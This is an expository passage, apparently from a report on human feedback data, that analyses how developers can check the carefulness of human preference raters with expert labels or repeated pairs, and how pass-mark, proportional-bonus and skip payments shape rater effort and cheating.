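Liu and colleagues compare two ways to monitor raters when preferences differ. An expert can label some of the same pairs, or the rater can label some pairs twice without being told which. In both cases, the chance that the two labels match is

(1 + cη)/2

where η is the rater's carefulness and c measures how informative the check is. For repeated pairs, c is 1 − δ, where δ/2 is the chance that a careful rater changes their mind. This formula assumes that the rater is careful both times or careless both times. If carefulness varied between the two readings, as in the earlier calculation, η² would replace η.

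For expert checks, c is the average of 4(P − ½)(Pₑ − ½), where P is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer and Pₑ is the chance that the expert does. If both are 70% on every pair, c is 0.16, and a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 58% of the time, hardly more than the 50% expected from guessing. With repeated pairs and δ = 0.1, c is 0.9 and a fully careful rater gives matching labels 95% of the time.

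The Fisher information in one check is c²/(1 − c²η²). For a rater with η = 0.8, a hundred expert checks estimate η with a standard error of 0.62, which is too large to be useful for a quantity between zero and one. A hundred repeated pairs reduce the standard error to 0.08.

On three of four real datasets, Liu and colleagues found that even an ideal expert test would need about 100 to 500 checks to tell careful raters from careless ones reasonably well. If a developer collected 1,000 labels a week and assessed raters weekly, experts would redo a large share of the work and might as well label the data themselves. The fourth dataset had clearer preferences and needed far fewer checks.

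The advantage of repeated pairs depends on careful raters rarely changing their minds. Liu and colleagues assume that δ is small, but participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their earlier preference only 68% of the time. If they were all reading carefully, δ was about 0.64, and a hundred repeated pairs would give a standard error of about 0.27. That is still much more precise than the expert checks above, but not precise enough to set anyone's pay.

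### Proportional bonuses and pass marks

Once a developer can measure carefulness, it has to decide how the results determine pay. Liu and colleagues study this with a principal–agent model, which economists use to describe hiring someone whose effort is hidden. The developer announces how pay will depend on n checks. The rater then chooses η to maximise the value of the pay minus the cost of the effort, and turns the job down if it is worth less than their next best option. Liu and colleagues assume that each further increase in η takes at least as much effort as the last, and that the rater dislikes uncertain pay.

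In the ideal case, the developer could observe η directly and pay exactly enough to compensate for the effort it wanted. With only n checks, pay depends partly on luck, and the developer must pay extra to make up for the risk. Liu and colleagues calculate how quickly this loss disappears as the number of checks grows:

| Contract | Loss compared with the ideal shrinks in proportion to | Effect of raising n from 100 to 10,000 |
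|---|---|---|
| Linear: the bonus is proportional to the share of checks passed | 1/n | Divides the loss by 100 |
| Binary: a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark | 1/√(n log n) | Divides the loss by about 14 |

No contract can beat the 1/n rate. Under a linear contract, every check affects pay, and luck averages out. A pass mark gives raters little reason to improve once they are safely above it. Suppose raters need to match their own labels on 70 of 100 repeated pairs, and c is 0.8. A rater with η = 0.8 passes 99.9% of the time. A rater who cuts η to 0.675 still passes about 96% of the time, and so can put in much less effort at little risk. As n grows, raters need a smaller margin above the pass mark to be safe, so they move closer to it and some risk of failure remains.

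Earlier work by Mira Frick and others found that the loss from a binary contract shrinks exponentially when workers choose between a few fixed levels of effort. But a rater's care can vary continuously, and a slight drop in care is much harder to detect than idleness.

Developers who can't impose fines overpay under a linear contract. Liu and colleagues show that, for a rater who doesn't mind risk, a linear contract reaches the ideal with any number of checks. Suppose a batch costs such a rater $50 × η² in effort, and c is again 0.8. To make η = 0.8 the best choice, the bonus must rise by $200 as the share of matching labels goes from zero to one. The rater matches 82% of the time and earns $164 for effort worth $32. The ideal contract would recover the other $132 with a negative base payment, in effect an entry fee. Without that fee, the developer overpays, and someone who guesses on everything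 still collects $100. Under the pass mark of 70, a guesser has less than one chance in 10,000 of getting any bonus. A developer who can't charge fees may therefore prefer a pass mark, or a bonus that rises gradually but starts well above the score that guessing would achieve.

### Faking consistency

Paying raters for consistency gives them a reason to fake it. Always choosing the longer answer takes almost no effort and earns a larger bonus than careful reading, since careful raters sometimes change their minds. Asking the same chatbot both times could also work.

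A mixture of checks makes cheating harder. Swapping the positions of the two answers exposes raters who always click on the same side, and golden questions in which the longer answer is clearly worse expose those who judge by length. A rater who relies on a good chatbot may pass all these checks. Reviewers in Cox's report looked for repetitive words and very fast work. Their guidelines told them not to use AI detectors, which were described as unreliable, and not to tell raters what had raised suspicion, because that would help raters hide the signs. A bonus scheme can't be fully secret, because raters respond only to rules they know about, but the developer can announce that it will pay for consistency and accuracy without revealing which pairs it will check.

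### How much to pay for a skip

A rater who reads a pair and can't judge it has done some work. The developer can't tell that rater from one who skipped the pair without reading it, so both receive the same payment for abstaining. That payment has to be high enough to discourage guessing and low enough that raters still read the pairs.

Suppose a rater earns an average of v for a label after reading a pair they can judge, and g for a guess. Reading costs c dollars in effort, and a share h of pairs turn out to be beyond the rater, although an expert knows the answer. Let s be the payment for a skip. Someone who reads every pair and skips when necessary earns (1 − h)v + hs − c per pair, compared with s for skipping everything. Reading is at least as good when s is no more than v − c/(1 − h). Skipping is at least as good as guessing when s is no less than g. The payment should therefore satisfy

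g ≤ s ≤ v − c/(1 − h)

If a correct label pays $2 and the rater is right 90% of the time on pairs they can judge, v (the expected pay for labeling such a pair) is $1.80 and g (the expected pay for guessing) is $1.00. If reading a pair costs the rater 40 cents and they can't judge a fifth of the pairs, any skip payment between $1.00 and $1.30 encourages both effort and honest skipping. If they can't judge half the pairs, only a skip payment of exactly $1.00 works, and if they can't judge more than half, no skip payment works.

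The objection that paying raters to skip encourages idleness is therefore strongest when raters can't judge much of what they receive. Google's old skipping rule for Gemini raters would have been hard to combine with good incentives if many prompts were outside the raters' fields. Sending raters mostly pairs they are qualified to judge lowers h and widens the range of payments that work. Larger rewards for correct labels also widen this range, because they raise v faster than g.
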